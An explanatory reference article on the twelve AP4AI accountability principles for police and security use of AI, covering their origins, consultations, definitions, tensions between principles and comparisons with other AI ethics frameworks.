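# The twelve AP4AI accountability principles for AI in law enforcement and security

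## What is AP4AI, and how did it arrive at twelve principles?

AP4AI (Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence) is a European research project and the framework it produced, which consists of twelve principles for holding police forces and other security bodies to account for their use of artificial intelligence (AI). CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University in England, leads the project with the Innovation Lab of Europol, the EU's police agency. The project began in 2021, and its 2022 report, the *AP4AI Framework Blueprint*, set out the principles. The framework covers what the EU calls internal security, meaning policing, border control, criminal justice and related work inside its territory.

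Sheffield Hallam University's *Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AP4AI)*, a case study on the UK government's website, lists all twelve principles: commitment to robust evidence, compellability, conduct, constructiveness, enforceability and redress, explainability, independence, learning organisation, legality, pluralism, transparency and universality.

### Partners and purpose

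Three other EU agencies support the project: Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work together across borders; CEPOL, which trains police; and the EU Agency for Asylum. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's report on Europol's announcement of the framework. CEPOL mostly helps with teaching. *Artificial Intelligence Innovations in Law Enforcement Training*, by Guia, Mihai and Kordaczuk-Wąs of CEPOL (2025), describes awareness sessions on the responsible use of AI that the agency supports.

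All these agencies belong to the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, a platform hosted by Europol's Innovation Lab, and AP4AI was one of the Hub's pilot projects. *Building the infrastructure*, a critical study by the civil liberties group Statewatch, traces the Hub to a decision by EU interior ministers in December 2019. The Hub's mandate, agreed the following year, was to assess the risks of new technologies and also to "foster the use and development" of them. AP4AI was therefore developed within a body responsible for promoting the tools that the principles are meant to constrain. Statewatch complains that decisions about security AI in the EU have largely escaped democratic scrutiny, but this criticism is about the surrounding institutions, and the study mentions AP4AI only in a list of projects.

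In 2021 eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, sent member states a questionnaire about AI, and 20 replied. According to Statewatch, national authorities were already developing or using automated translation, chatbots, biometric recognition, video analysis and tools for sifting airline passenger records. Very few had an AI strategy specific to justice and home affairs. The authorities thought human-supervised AI was more feasible than unsupervised real-time biometric recognition.

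When Sheffield Hallam University described the project, it said such tools could help police because criminals increasingly operate online and software can find patterns in more data than any team of investigators could read. Its examples included large-scale fraud and the sharing of child abuse material. It also said that the use of AI had to stay proportionate and ethical. Little law had been written to ensure this. The EU's AI Act passed only in 2024 and was still a proposal when CENTRIC released the first version of a self-assessment tool based on the principles.

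The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security (2022) recorded practitioners' discussion of this gap at its annual event in Brussels that September. One panel agreed that AI needed regulation but warned against too much of it. Another worried about fitting "a non-accountable technology" into a justice system that rests on accountability. Its members also said accuracy matters because, if face recognition on video produces many false matches, police end up investigating more people than is necessary or proportionate.

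### What the project means by accountability

CENTRIC's *Guidance for Implementing AI Accountability in Policing* (2025), written for British police forces, defines accountability as an organisation acknowledging its responsibility to act in line with "the legitimate expectations of stakeholders" and accepting the consequences, "legal or otherwise", if it fails. The guidance credits this definition to a 2022 article about AP4AI by CENTRIC's director, Babak Akhgar, and four co-authors.

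The definition holds organisations to what people may legitimately expect, which can be stricter than what the law requires. An organisation that explains itself fully but faces no consequences for wrongdoing meets only the first half of the definition.

In *From Lab to Law*, a set of slides from 2025, Saskia Bayerl, CENTRIC's head of research, defines accountability as justification plus monitoring plus enforcement. A police force gives reasons for using a system, somebody else can watch what the force does with it, and somebody can impose a consequence or a correction. To describe the purpose of accountability, she quotes the political scientist Andreas Schedler, who wrote in 1999 of "preventing and redressing abuses of power". Schedler's essay appeared in a book about new democracies and was about restraining governments. AP4AI borrows from that tradition and applies it to a police force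 that has bought software, which is why so many of the twelve principles concern the people who oversee the force and so few concern the technical quality of the system.

Other definitions put more weight on the duty to answer. The political scientist Mark Bovens, drawing on earlier writers, describes accountability as a social relationship in which an actor feels obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct to some significant other. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, also define it as answerability, which they say depends on three conditions: someone recognises an authority, that authority can ask questions, and power has limits. AP4AI's definition explicitly includes both the duty to answer and the consequences.

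Accountability differs from responsibility and liability. Suppose face recognition software wrongly matches a shopper to a wanted man, and officers arrest her. The analyst who passed on the match was responsible for checking it, because that was the analyst's task. The force is liable if a court finds the arrest unlawful and orders compensation. The force is accountable if it must explain to an oversight body (a regulator, court or committee that examines its work) why it used the software at all, open its records, and change or stop the practice when told to. The force has this duty even if the analyst followed every instruction and the court finds the arrest lawful.

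The project also calls for much of this work to be done in advance. CENTRIC distinguishes proactive accountability, where a force keeps evidence of its decisions and risks before anyone complains, from reactive accountability, where it has agreed procedures for correcting failures.

### The consultations

Sheffield Hallam University gives the method in three steps: the team assessed existing practice, interviewed experts, and then consulted the public.

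The experts came from 28 countries. Infosecurity Magazine lists them as law enforcement officials, lawyers and prosecutors, specialists in data protection and fundamental rights, and people from technical fields and industry. That mix is sensible, because the framework has to work for courts and regulators as well as police. Neither of these accounts gives the number of experts or names a principle that they added, dropped or reworded.

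The public survey reached more than 6,000 people in 30 countries: the 27 EU member states, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia. Europol's announcement gave the number as more than 5,500, probably because it came before all the answers were in. Two results received most of the publicity. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 87% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that police should use AI to protect children and vulnerable groups and to investigate criminals and criminal organisations, and that over 90% said police should be held accountable for how they use AI and for its consequences.

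These are big majorities, but the first figure concerns AI used for the purposes that people are least likely to oppose. It doesn't show how many would accept live face recognition in a shopping street, or software that scores people for their risk of offending. The national samples are also small, since 6,000 people across 30 countries makes about 200 in each. Even if every national sample were random, a figure for a single country would have a margin of error of around seven percentage points either way, and a figure for a minority within that country would be close to useless.

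The survey did fill a hole. Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI* describes the researchers' reasoning: accountable use of AI has to balance what the technology can do, what the law allows and what people will support, and nobody had previously captured the third. (That goes slightly too far, since Bayerl, Akhgar and others had published a comparison of citizens in Greece, Italy and Spain in 2021.)

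Two 2022 reports present the results. One summarises the expert consultations. The other, the Framework Blueprint by Akhgar and eight co-authors, presents the twelve principles and the first results of the citizen survey.

### A later set of interviews

Three CENTRIC researchers later interviewed 111 people in eight countries and asked a more open question: what should police forces do "to safeguard you from negative effects of AI systems"? The study, *Citizen Perspectives on Necessary Safeguards to the Use of AI* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023), is useful here because interviewees had to come up with their own ideas. It was part of AIDA, another EU-funded project on AI in law enforcement. It was not a source for the principles; it cites the Blueprint as existing work.

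Participants were aged 19 to 83. About 58% had no personal experience of cybercrime or terrorism, roughly a third had experienced some form of cybercrime, and 4.5% had experienced terrorism. The research partners in each country could recruit whichever groups interested them, so the sample does not represent any national population. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since it gives 44 men and 69 women, a total of 113.

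The interviewees made 113 suggestions, which Ezzeddine and colleagues sorted into seven groups. Education and law came up often. People wanted officers trained to handle AI, outside experts to help them, and schools to teach children how data collection works. They also wanted national and international rules with "well-defined and well-enforced limits", preferably under an independent agency. Some asked for regular evaluation of the tools and for anonymised data, others for careful vetting of staff, and many insisted that a human make the final decision. Privacy measures, such as collecting less data or asking for consent, came up less often than the researchers had expected.

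A small group thought that police should not use AI. A few people saw no harm in it, and a few others thought harm was inevitable. The researchers conclude that, apart from some worries about facial recognition, people object more to how police use AI than to police using it at all. This agrees with the survey, although there were too few interviews in each country to compare different groups of citizens.

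### Does the evidence support these twelve?

CENTRIC calls the principles "empirically verified" on its project page. The survey is good evidence that large majorities approve of police AI for serious crime and also want police to answer for it. But the published percentages do not show that accountability requires these twelve principles, and the same 90% agreement would be consistent with a list of six or twenty. Someone who agrees that the police should be accountable for their AI has not said whether accountability needs a principle of pluralism, or whether transparency and explainability should be separate principles.

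The project's reply is that if accountability means meeting legitimate expectations, somebody has to find out what people expect. Sheffield Hallam University argues similarly that the framework is for citizens, so they must say what they expect of the police. On this view, the public sets the standard and the experts turn it into workable rules.

The word "legitimate" is hard to apply because a majority may expect something that the law forbids, or may not mind a tool whose errors fall mainly on a minority. Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, told the Brussels event that any limit on a fundamental right has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, as the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security reported. No survey can settle whether a given use passes that test. After CENTRIC's later work with British police, Bayerl wrote in *AI Accountability in Policing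 and Security (AIPAS)* that "the public is not a uniform entity", and that different publics need to know different things and trust different sources. A percentage pooled across 30 countries hides these differences.

So the list itself must rest mainly on the experts, and CENTRIC's later account supports this. In its 2025 guidance, CENTRIC says that the twelve principles, a renamed version of the originals, were developed with police practitioners and with legal, ethics and industry experts, and it does not mention the public at that point. Expert judgement is a respectable basis, because a prosecutor knows what evidence a court will accept, a data protection specialist knows what a regulator can demand, and people from 28 countries are likely to notice a principle that makes sense in only one legal system. But such a group cannot easily vouch that the list is complete. By the published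 description, its members were professionals who run, supply, advise or supervise the security services, while the people whom the police stop, search and watch took part as survey respondents.

The interviews allow a rough check for gaps. Several of the interviewees' suggestions clearly fit the twelve principles: an independent agency fits independence, enforced legal limits fit legality and enforceability, and repeated evaluation and training fit learning organisation. But no principle is named for human control of the final decision, which interviewees repeatedly demanded, and none is devoted to collecting less data or to the option of not using AI. Data limits could come under legality, since data protection law already imposes them. The interviewers also asked about safeguards in general, not accountability, so a suggestion without its own principle is not necessarily a gap in the framework.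 Whether the principles cover a demand depends heavily on how each is worded, because a heading as broad as legality or conduct can include almost anything.

Researchers could test the list directly by identifying which principle would have caught each known failure of police AI. The list would be too short if none of the twelve would have caught some of the failures, and too long if one principle would have caught only failures that others would have caught too.

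## What does each of the twelve principles require?

For a workshop in Brussels in March 2023, the AP4AI project defined each of its principles in a single sentence. The slide, part of the European Commission's *CERIS Workshop on Artificial Intelligence in Security Research* (2023), uses the original names. The short definitions below follow that wording, which is a year later than the 2022 report. Most of the reasons and practical duties come from CENTRIC's guidance of May 2025, which restates all twelve principles and renames six of them:

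| AP4AI name | Name in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| Legality | Lawfulness |
| Universality | Completeness |
| Pluralism | Inclusivity |
| Independence | Impartiality |
| Commitment to robust evidence | Proof |
| Learning organisation | Learning |

The principles come from AP4AI, despite their new names. A note on CENTRIC's page listing them refers readers to *AP4AI* by Akhgar, Bayerl and colleagues (2022), the source of its definition of accountability. In AIPAS's *AI Accountability in Policing and Security* (2025), the team that produced the guidance also describes its UK project as building on AP4AI.

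AP4AI presents the twelve as one list. The four groups below (scope, information, power to act, and behaviour) are this reference's own.

A hypothetical example shows what the principles require in practice. A police force wants to buy a face-matching tool from a private vendor. The tool compares a still from a security camera with the force's custody photographs and gives an analyst a ranked list of likely matches, each with a score.

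### Scope: legality, universality and pluralism

Legality means that police use AI entirely within the law. Under the 2025 wording, the force using the AI must prove that it does. The force must also follow its own policies and make them easy to find. The principle names no statute because AP4AI wanted the set, which Akhgar and colleagues call "universal and jurisdiction-neutral", to work in any country. Each force must identify the laws that apply to it. Before signing the contract for the face-matching tool, the force would have to identify its legal power to keep and search custody photographs. In Britain it would also have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it processes.

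CENTRIC treats the law as a starting point and describes the other principles as, in some ways, "Lawfulness Plus", in keeping with AP4AI's broad definition of accountability.

Universality requires that somebody be able to monitor and assess every aspect of the force's use of AI. The 2025 wording explicitly includes partners and subcontractors. CENTRIC explains that several organisations contribute to any AI system, so the public must also have confidence in the companies that designed, built and supplied it. The principle also applies throughout the system's life. The presidency of the Council of the European Union, in *Artificial intelligence from a law enforcement perspective* (2023), describes the framework as support for practitioners at every stage, from design and purchase to later modification.

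But the principle is addressed to the police, who can bind a vendor only by contract, and the vendor may have more bargaining power. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), British MPs and peers complain that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee was writing about AI in general, but a police force negotiating with a large supplier could easily face the same problem. For the face-matching tool, universality would require the contract and the force's records to cover the training photographs, the company that hosts the data and every subcontractor. When the force retires the tool, the vendor would have to delete its copies of the data too.

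The 2025 definition adds that if the accountability arrangements leave something out, perhaps because no law covers it, protecting fundamental rights comes first. This is the clearest rule of priority in the twelve definitions.

Pluralism gives every group involved in or affected by police AI a voice in monitoring and assessing it. CENTRIC argues that this reduces the risk of actual or perceived bias that arises when a system's regulators all seem to come from the same background as its users. The force has to identify those groups, which might include children, people with disabilities, religious communities and local businesses. For the face-matching tool, the force would invite people from the communities it stops and searches most often to help write the policy and review the results. Under the 2025 wording, they should also take part in reviewing the deployment and drawing lessons from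 it, so one public meeting after the purchase would not be enough.

Universality and pluralism are easy to confuse, and the 2023 wording of both includes the phrase "without exception". Universality concerns the parts of the system and its suppliers, while pluralism concerns people. A force that lets a panel of retired detectives inspect every subcontractor satisfies universality but not pluralism. If a force has a broad citizens' panel but bars it from asking about the vendor's training data, it satisfies pluralism but not universality.

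### Information: transparency, explainability and robust evidence

Transparency means that the groups who judge police use of AI can easily get all the information they need to assess it and to enforce consequences. In the 2025 version, this information must show why using the system is necessary and proportionate, identify foreseeable risks and describe the accountability arrangements. CENTRIC's reason is that people affected by a system should be able to judge it for themselves. They can't do this if they don't know the system exists, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware of AI that affects them. The force would therefore tell the public that it has a face-matching tool, what it uses the tool for, whose photographs it searches, how often the tool is wrong and where to complain.

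Explainability requires police to be able to explain their AI practices, systems and decisions fully to the public and to oversight bodies. This includes explaining a system to engineers and lawyers, but CENTRIC considers it harder to explain one in ordinary language. Citizens and their representatives need such an explanation before they can take part in decisions or challenge them. CENTRIC suggests that forces write a basic level of explainability into their contracts with suppliers.

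Police have their own reason to want explainable AI. In *Policing in an AI-Driven World* (Police Chief Magazine, 2024), Europol argues that investigators must know the limits and uncertainty of a model's output, and that tools they can't explain could undermine the criminal justice system. But it also describes explainable AI as a field of research, "not a product that can be bought". That is a problem for a principle that expects police to explain everything "fully", because a vendor may be unable to say why its software gave one face a higher score than another. The force can still explain its procedure: where the image came from, what the score means, how often matches with that score turn out to be wrong, and what the analyst did to check. If the force arrests a woman because of a match, it should be able to explain all this to her lawyer in technical terms and to her in plain ones.

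Transparency means giving people access to information, and explainability means making that information understandable. A police force that posts the vendor's 400-page technical manual online has been transparent but has explained very little. A press officer who describes the tool clearly but omits its error rate has explained the tool without being transparent.

Commitment to robust evidence means that police provide evidence good enough for others to judge their use of AI with confidence. CENTRIC points out that police already know how to gather and present reliable evidence, and asks them to treat their own AI with the same rigour. The evidence should meet the investigative standards of integrity, credibility and continuity (an unbroken record of who handled it). The greater the possible impact of the system, the better the evidence should be. Police must also consider the impact of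 *not* using the system, so a force's case has to take into account what detectives could achieve by ordinary methods.

Much of this work concerns data, because bias can enter when someone chooses, designs, collects or prepares a dataset. CENTRIC wants the force to document any known bias, reduce it where necessary and check that the results are statistically valid for everyone whose data the system uses. The force would test the face-matching tool on its own grainy camera stills, because the vendor's advertised accuracy figures would not be enough. It would also compare error rates by sex and ethnic group and log every search.

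### Power to act: independence, compellability, enforceability and redress

This information is of little use if the people who receive it answer to the chief constable or cannot act on it. One respondent to AP4AI's citizen consultation, whose answer the project showed at the European Commission workshop, would "never" trust the police with AI. The respondent argued that states had faced no consequences for using the Pegasus spyware against people who were not terrorists, and that nothing would stop the police from doing the same.

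The first safeguard is independence. The 2023 wording requires the people who monitor the police and enforce consequences to be totally independent of both the police and the organisations that design AI systems. The 2025 wording is less strict. CENTRIC says courts and regulators usually have this independence already, but complete independence inside a police force is "almost impossible" because many key decision-makers work for the same organisation. It asks instead for "a degree of independence", wherever practicable, from the managers of those who design, buy, supply or deploy the system. This covers personal, political, financial and functional ties, and the force must identify and deal with any conflict of interest. The superintendent who championed the face-matching tool could not lead its review, and a consultant on the vendor's payroll could not approve its test results.

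Compellability means that somebody can make the police give access to any information, systems or individuals needed to judge their use of AI. An outside body usually gets this power from legislation. CENTRIC also wants forces to create formal duties in their own policies, so that an overseer can get the records without going to court. Contracts matter too, because a vendor may hold some of the information and regard it as a trade secret. The guidance cites an AI covenant of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which brings together the heads of the UK's forces. The covenant calls for arrangements that let a third party examine an algorithm's workings and data from an "adversarial perspective", which means actively looking for faults. If a regulator asked about the face-matching tool, the force would have to hand over the search log, make the analyst available for interview and give the regulator's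 experts access to the software. The force would need the vendor to agree to this before signing the contract, because it would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

The 2023 sentence on enforceability and redress covers only enforcement, meaning that somebody can compel the police to comply with all requests to improve their AI practices. The 2025 definition also covers people whom the system has harmed, and requires mechanisms that give people "an effective remedy". Sheffield Hallam University also describes redress as necessary for real accountability, and says that people need independent and transparent procedures for challenging decisions.

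CENTRIC calls this the "so what?" element and says accountability is much weaker without it. It includes complaints and court cases, professional discipline, and contractual claims against suppliers. Oversight bodies should also be able to intervene, order a policy review and publish their findings. Some of these powers have to come from outside the force and may not exist. The Joint Committee on Human Rights describes UK law on AI as patchy, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them, and says some people harmed by AI will not get redress as a result. In the face-matching case, a woman the force wrongly arrested should be able to complain to someone outside the force, have her record corrected and seek compensation. A regulator should be able to order the force to change how it uses the tool or to stop using it.

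Compellability is the power to obtain information, while enforceability is the power to impose a change or a consequence, although the 2023 definitions of both use the word "compel". An oversight body with only compellability could read every search log but could not make the police force correct a repeated mistake. If it had only enforceability, it could order changes but would depend on the force to tell it what had gone wrong.

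### Behaviour: conduct, constructiveness and learning organisation

Conduct requires all police uses of AI to follow professional standards strictly. In the 2025 wording, it applies to individual officers and the organisation, and extends their existing duties of integrity and ethical behaviour to their work with AI. CENTRIC gives public trust as the reason, and adds that partners from different legal systems may need closer scrutiny when they share a system. An analyst using the face-matching tool would have to treat a match as a lead to check, and would face discipline for looking up a neighbour out of curiosity.

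None of the twelve definitions, in either wording, mentions human control of the final decision, although it would fit under the conduct principle. In the introduction to its guidance, CENTRIC states that a human must be the ultimate decision-maker for all AI that affects the public, that there must be a way to stop a system that goes wrong, and that users should know when and how to overrule the system's output. A British force that follows the guidance therefore has a duty to keep the final decision under human control.

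Constructiveness requires both the police and the groups that assess them always to deal with each other constructively. CENTRIC reasons that accountability is "more than criticism" and that everyone involved should want the system to improve. If campaigners reported that the face-matching tool misidentified Black women more often than other people, the force would share its test results and the campaigners would say what changes they wanted. This principle is probably the hardest of the twelve to check, because it concerns an attitude. A force could also use it to dismiss an opponent as unhelpful. The 2025 definition offers some protection against that, since it includes inviting challenge and recognising that disagreement can lead to better solutions. Even so, someone who thinks the force should not have the tool at all may not have "a shared aim of improvement" with the force.

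A learning organisation is continually willing to change its AI practices as it learns more. The 2025 name drops "organisation", and the definition now covers suppliers and oversight bodies as well as the police. CENTRIC argues that technology, law and social attitudes change, so a force should not treat deployment as the end of the process. Contracts should allow for unplanned updates, and lessons from an old system should carry over to its replacement. After a wrongful arrest, for example, the force would find out whether the image, the software or the analyst was at fault, correct the problem, tell the vendor, and then check that the correction had worked.

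### Where the principles conflict

The most obvious conflict is between openness and operational secrecy. The 2023 definition of transparency makes no exception for secrecy. It requires all relevant information to be fully accessible to the groups that judge the police, and under pluralism those groups include everyone affected. Taken literally, this could entitle a suspect to learn that detectives searched for his face yesterday. The 2025 definition is more realistic because it makes transparency "subject to operational sensitivities", but that phrase is so vague that a force could use it to justify withholding almost anything.

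Elsewhere in the guidance, CENTRIC limits the exception through a policy called Maximum Transparency by Default. Public bodies disclose as much as possible, and whoever wants to withhold something must show a compelling reason, such as public safety or personal privacy. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Europol's separate method for the ethical use of technology also requires police to justify secrecy rather than openness. Compellability also helps, because a regulator can inspect in confidence what the force can't publish. The force could publish the face-matching tool's error rates and its policy for using it, and show the details of live searches only to the regulator. The draft AI Act made a similar compromise. A Commission official told the European Commission workshop that high-risk systems would go into a public EU database, but without the instructions for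 use if these could jeopardise security or an investigation.

Pluralism and independence are harder to reconcile. The 2023 definition of pluralism gives every group involved in AI use a voice in monitoring it, including the analysts who run the tool and the vendor who built it. But the people who monitor the police must be totally independent of both. The milder 2025 wording allows a solution, because a force can meet its duty to deal with conflicts of interest by letting the vendor and analysts give evidence to a review panel without voting on its findings.

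Robust evidence can also conflict with legality. A complete log of searches helps an investigator reconstruct a wrongful arrest, but it also records whose faces the police have looked for. To compare error rates by ethnic group, the force has to process data about ethnicity, which the law protects more strictly than most personal data. CENTRIC wants forces to show that all their processing of personal data is necessary and proportionate. When they retire a system, they must check whether they have a legal or public interest duty to preserve its data, and record why they kept or deleted each dataset. The force therefore has to justify its decision, but CENTRIC leaves it to decide how long to keep a search log.

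Learning makes evidence go out of date. If the vendor updates the face-matching software in June, the force's March tests were run on a different product. The update may also add functions that nobody approved, such as estimating a person's age or mood, and CENTRIC warns that AI is especially prone to this kind of "mission creep". CENTRIC asks forces to have a clear strategy for updates, and asks users to check that they are still using the system for the purposes their force authorised. For the face-matching tool, it would be sensible to repeat the accuracy tests after every significant update and to keep new functions switched off until someone has approved them.

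## How do the principles differ from earlier AI ethics frameworks?

By the time AP4AI began in 2021, governments, companies and campaign groups had published dozens of lists of principles for AI. Sheffield Hallam University describes an assessment of existing practice as the project's first step, but its case study doesn't name the lists the team read. Akhgar and colleagues present the principles as a way for practitioners to support existing governance and accountability mechanisms through self-audit, monitoring and review. As described, the twelve principles work alongside other rules, which helps explain why they leave so much out.

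### Accountability as one item on a list

The best-known European predecessor is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability). The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* lists the requirements as human control, reliable and secure technology, privacy and sound data handling, transparency, fairness and diversity, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Accountability comes last, as a complement to the other six, and covers auditability, reporting and reducing harm, handling trade-offs, and redress.

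The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own five principles a month later. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. In 2019 the accountability principle was one sentence, which made organisations accountable for the proper functioning of their AI systems and "for the respect of the above principles". The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* gives the current wording, which keeps that sentence and adds duties to keep datasets and decisions traceable and to manage risk at every stage of a system's life. The OECD moved those duties from the safety principle when it revised the text in 2024.

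*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes and measured how common each was. The themes were privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Accountability appeared in all but one of the documents, so it was not a neglected value before AP4AI. But the theme covered many different things, including impact assessments, audits, monitoring bodies, appeals, legal liability and environmental responsibility. Novelli and colleagues similarly argue that people across the field often define accountability in AI too imprecisely because the word can refer to so many different values, practices and measures.

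### Twelve parts of one idea

Bayerl says the tricky part of putting accountability into practice is the question "accountable for what and to whom". The OECD's four principles besides accountability describe what an organisation must answer for, but the OECD says much less about who may question it. Most of AP4AI's principles instead concern the people who judge the police.

The OECD's concept of accountability lets a police force choose whether to allow an audit, while AP4AI's compellability principle is meant to take that choice away. For the OECD, accountability implies an expectation that guides conduct and lets an organisation explain its decisions. If something goes wrong, the organisation should also act to ensure a better outcome in future. It can demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions, or by "conducting or allowing auditing where justified". The OECD uses a separate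 term, liability, for adverse legal consequences.

Novelli and colleagues break accountability into seven features: context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications. The agent is whoever has to answer, and the forum is whoever hears and judges the answer. The AP4AI principles address nearly all of these features. In AP4AI, the agent is the police force, universality sets the range, independence and pluralism shape the forum, and enforceability supplies the implications. Transparency, explainability, robust evidence and compellability belong to the process. The principles cover standards least, mainly through legality and conduct, which both rely on rules written elsewhere.

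Several of the twelve principles closely resemble those in earlier frameworks. All of those frameworks include transparency, usually combined with explainability, which AP4AI treats as a separate principle. The EU group includes redress in its accountability requirement, while Australia's AI ethics principles, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission reproduces, list the ability to challenge an outcome separately from accountability. Robust evidence resembles auditability and traceability. Pluralism has a precedent in the EU guidelines, which include stakeholder participation under diversity and fairness.

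None of the EU group's seven requirements, the OECD's five principles or Fjeld's eight themes is devoted to compellability, an outsider's power to obtain records and question staff. Constructiveness has no obvious counterpart either and, unusually, it places a duty on critics as well as on the organisation they criticise. Conduct is closer to Fjeld and colleagues' theme of professional responsibility, but that theme covers people who develop and deploy AI in general, whereas AP4AI's principle relies on the professional standards of the police. The closest match for the learning organisation principle is the OECD's expectation of a better outcome next time, which applies only after a bad outcome.

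These additions make sense for policing because most police forces already have some version of a disciplinary code, an inspectorate and a court that will examine their evidence. AP4AI could therefore write principles that depend on all three. That wouldn't work in a list that has to suit a bank, a hospital and a music app, since its users may not have them.

### Values without a principle of their own

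The older lists name several values that AP4AI doesn't. The right-hand column below shows which of the twelve principles a police force would probably have to look under to find them.

| Value | Place in the EU guidelines of 2019 | Nearest place in AP4AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Legality, pluralism |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Legality |
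| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Legality, robust evidence |
| Accuracy | Part of technical robustness and safety | Robust evidence |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | Conduct |

AP4AI's defenders can reply that its principles cover these values indirectly. Sheffield Hallam University makes a similar argument in its case study for the UK government, which compares AP4AI with the five principles that a 2023 white paper set for British regulators: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The university acknowledges that AP4AI "does not relate directly" to the five. Even so, accountability and redress fit easily, and transparency fits fairly well.

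AP4AI addresses fairness through the law. The university says the principles include legal considerations so that users take account of regulation, technical standards and national law, including the protection of human rights and privacy. This can work well where the law is strong. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to find out whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. A force that took legality seriously would have checked for this even without a separate principle of fairness.

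The same case study also shows the argument's weakness, because it describes AI regulation as absent and lists the lack of a UK regulatory standard among AP4AI's limitations. Equality and data protection law did exist, but the legality principle would miss anything those laws did not cover. The problem would be worse in a country with weak discrimination law, because its police force would be held to a weak standard of fairness. The EU's expert group took a safer approach. It assumed that AI had to be lawful and used its guidelines to set out what ethics and robustness required beyond the law.

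The mapping is less convincing on safety. The case study cites AP4AI's self-assessment tool, which lets a force check whether its use of AI meets the twelve principles and carry out its own "due diligence" on security and safety. But none of the principles sets a safety standard, so a good result shows mainly that the force has examined safety and can prove that it did. If the evidence showed that a system was unsafe, an overseer could object, but would have to decide what level of risk was unacceptable.

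This approach has some merit, because no general list could set the right error rate for every tool. A mistake in sorting traffic complaints matters far less than a mistaken arrest. AP4AI at least tries to ensure that informed and independent people make the judgement. The drawback is that they have to think of asking about accuracy themselves, whereas a list that included it would remind them.

### INTERPOL and UNICRI start from values

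The closest comparison is with another framework written for the police. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, developed it with UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. The first edition (UNICRI, 2023) already had headings for privacy, accuracy, safety, fairness and human control. The revised version, INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024), keeps five core principles: lawfulness, minimisation of harm, human autonomy, fairness and good governance. It lists fifteen "instrumental" principles under these as means of achieving them. Accountability is the last of the fifteen and takes up about half a page.

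That half page is mostly about identifying who is responsible for a decision made with the help of AI. INTERPOL and UNICRI justify this by the imbalance of power between police and public, which could grow when the police use complex systems that few people understand. Elsewhere they call for systems that either internal or external auditors can assess, and they include a right to challenge decisions and seek redress. The document has no equivalent of AP4AI's demand that the people who judge the police be independent of them. INTERPOL and UNICRI knew of AP4AI, since an annex lists its 2022 report as one of three sources for the document's concepts on AI, along with the EU guidelines and a 2021 UNESCO recommendation.

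INTERPOL and UNICRI instead give a force a method for deciding whether to use a system at all. Their example is a unit that wants software to scan phones and computers seized in child abuse investigations and flag suspicious conversations. The unit first identifies whose rights the software would affect, including those of the victims and of anyone else who exchanged messages with the suspect. It then looks for a legal basis, and if the law doesn't clearly provide one, the unit should not buy the software. Next it asks whether it has a legitimate goal, such as protecting children, rather than just wanting to see how the product performs. It then asks whether the scanning is necessary, and stops scanning when the investigation closes. Finally, the unit weighs the intrusion against the goal and looks for a product that protects privacy better.

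Under AP4AI the same unit would have to show that the scanning was lawful, keep evidence of how well it worked, and open its records to an independent body. The legality principle could cover much of the five-step test, at least in Europe, where human rights law already requires necessity and proportionality. But it would cover little of the harm that INTERPOL and UNICRI count beyond interference with rights. Their definition includes damage to people's mental, social or economic well-being that breaks no law. They also count the waste when inaccurate software sends officers to a place where no crime has happened.

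INTERPOL and UNICRI's example of an emergency call system is even harder for AP4AI to handle. Software that transcribes and sorts calls may not recognise the speech of a caller who has an unfamiliar accent or is too frightened to speak clearly. INTERPOL and UNICRI want training data that represents the accents, languages and speech abilities of the local population, and a rapid transfer to a human operator when the software fails. They derive the first safeguard from fairness and the second from human control. A force using AP4AI might arrive at both if it consulted the right callers under pluralism and tested the system properly, but it would have to work out for itself what to look for.

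When instrumental principles conflict, such as accuracy and explainability, INTERPOL and UNICRI also allow a force to trade one against the other, provided that it records the decision and upholds all five core principles. In theory, a force could therefore partly compromise accountability, which would make no sense in AP4AI.

The two frameworks work better together than alone, since one gives more detail on what good use looks like and the other on who checks it. Europol seems to see a need for both. It has a separate method for the ethical use of technology, which involves identifying moral concerns and weighing risks against benefits, according to heise online's *New guidelines*. Some researchers make refusal an explicit option. The workshop form in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) had three boxes for classifying a police use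 of AI, the third being "Unacceptable risk, do not deploy". AP4AI has no such box, although an illegal use would fail its legality principle and an overseer with enough power could stop a lawful one.

### Are the twelve any less vague?

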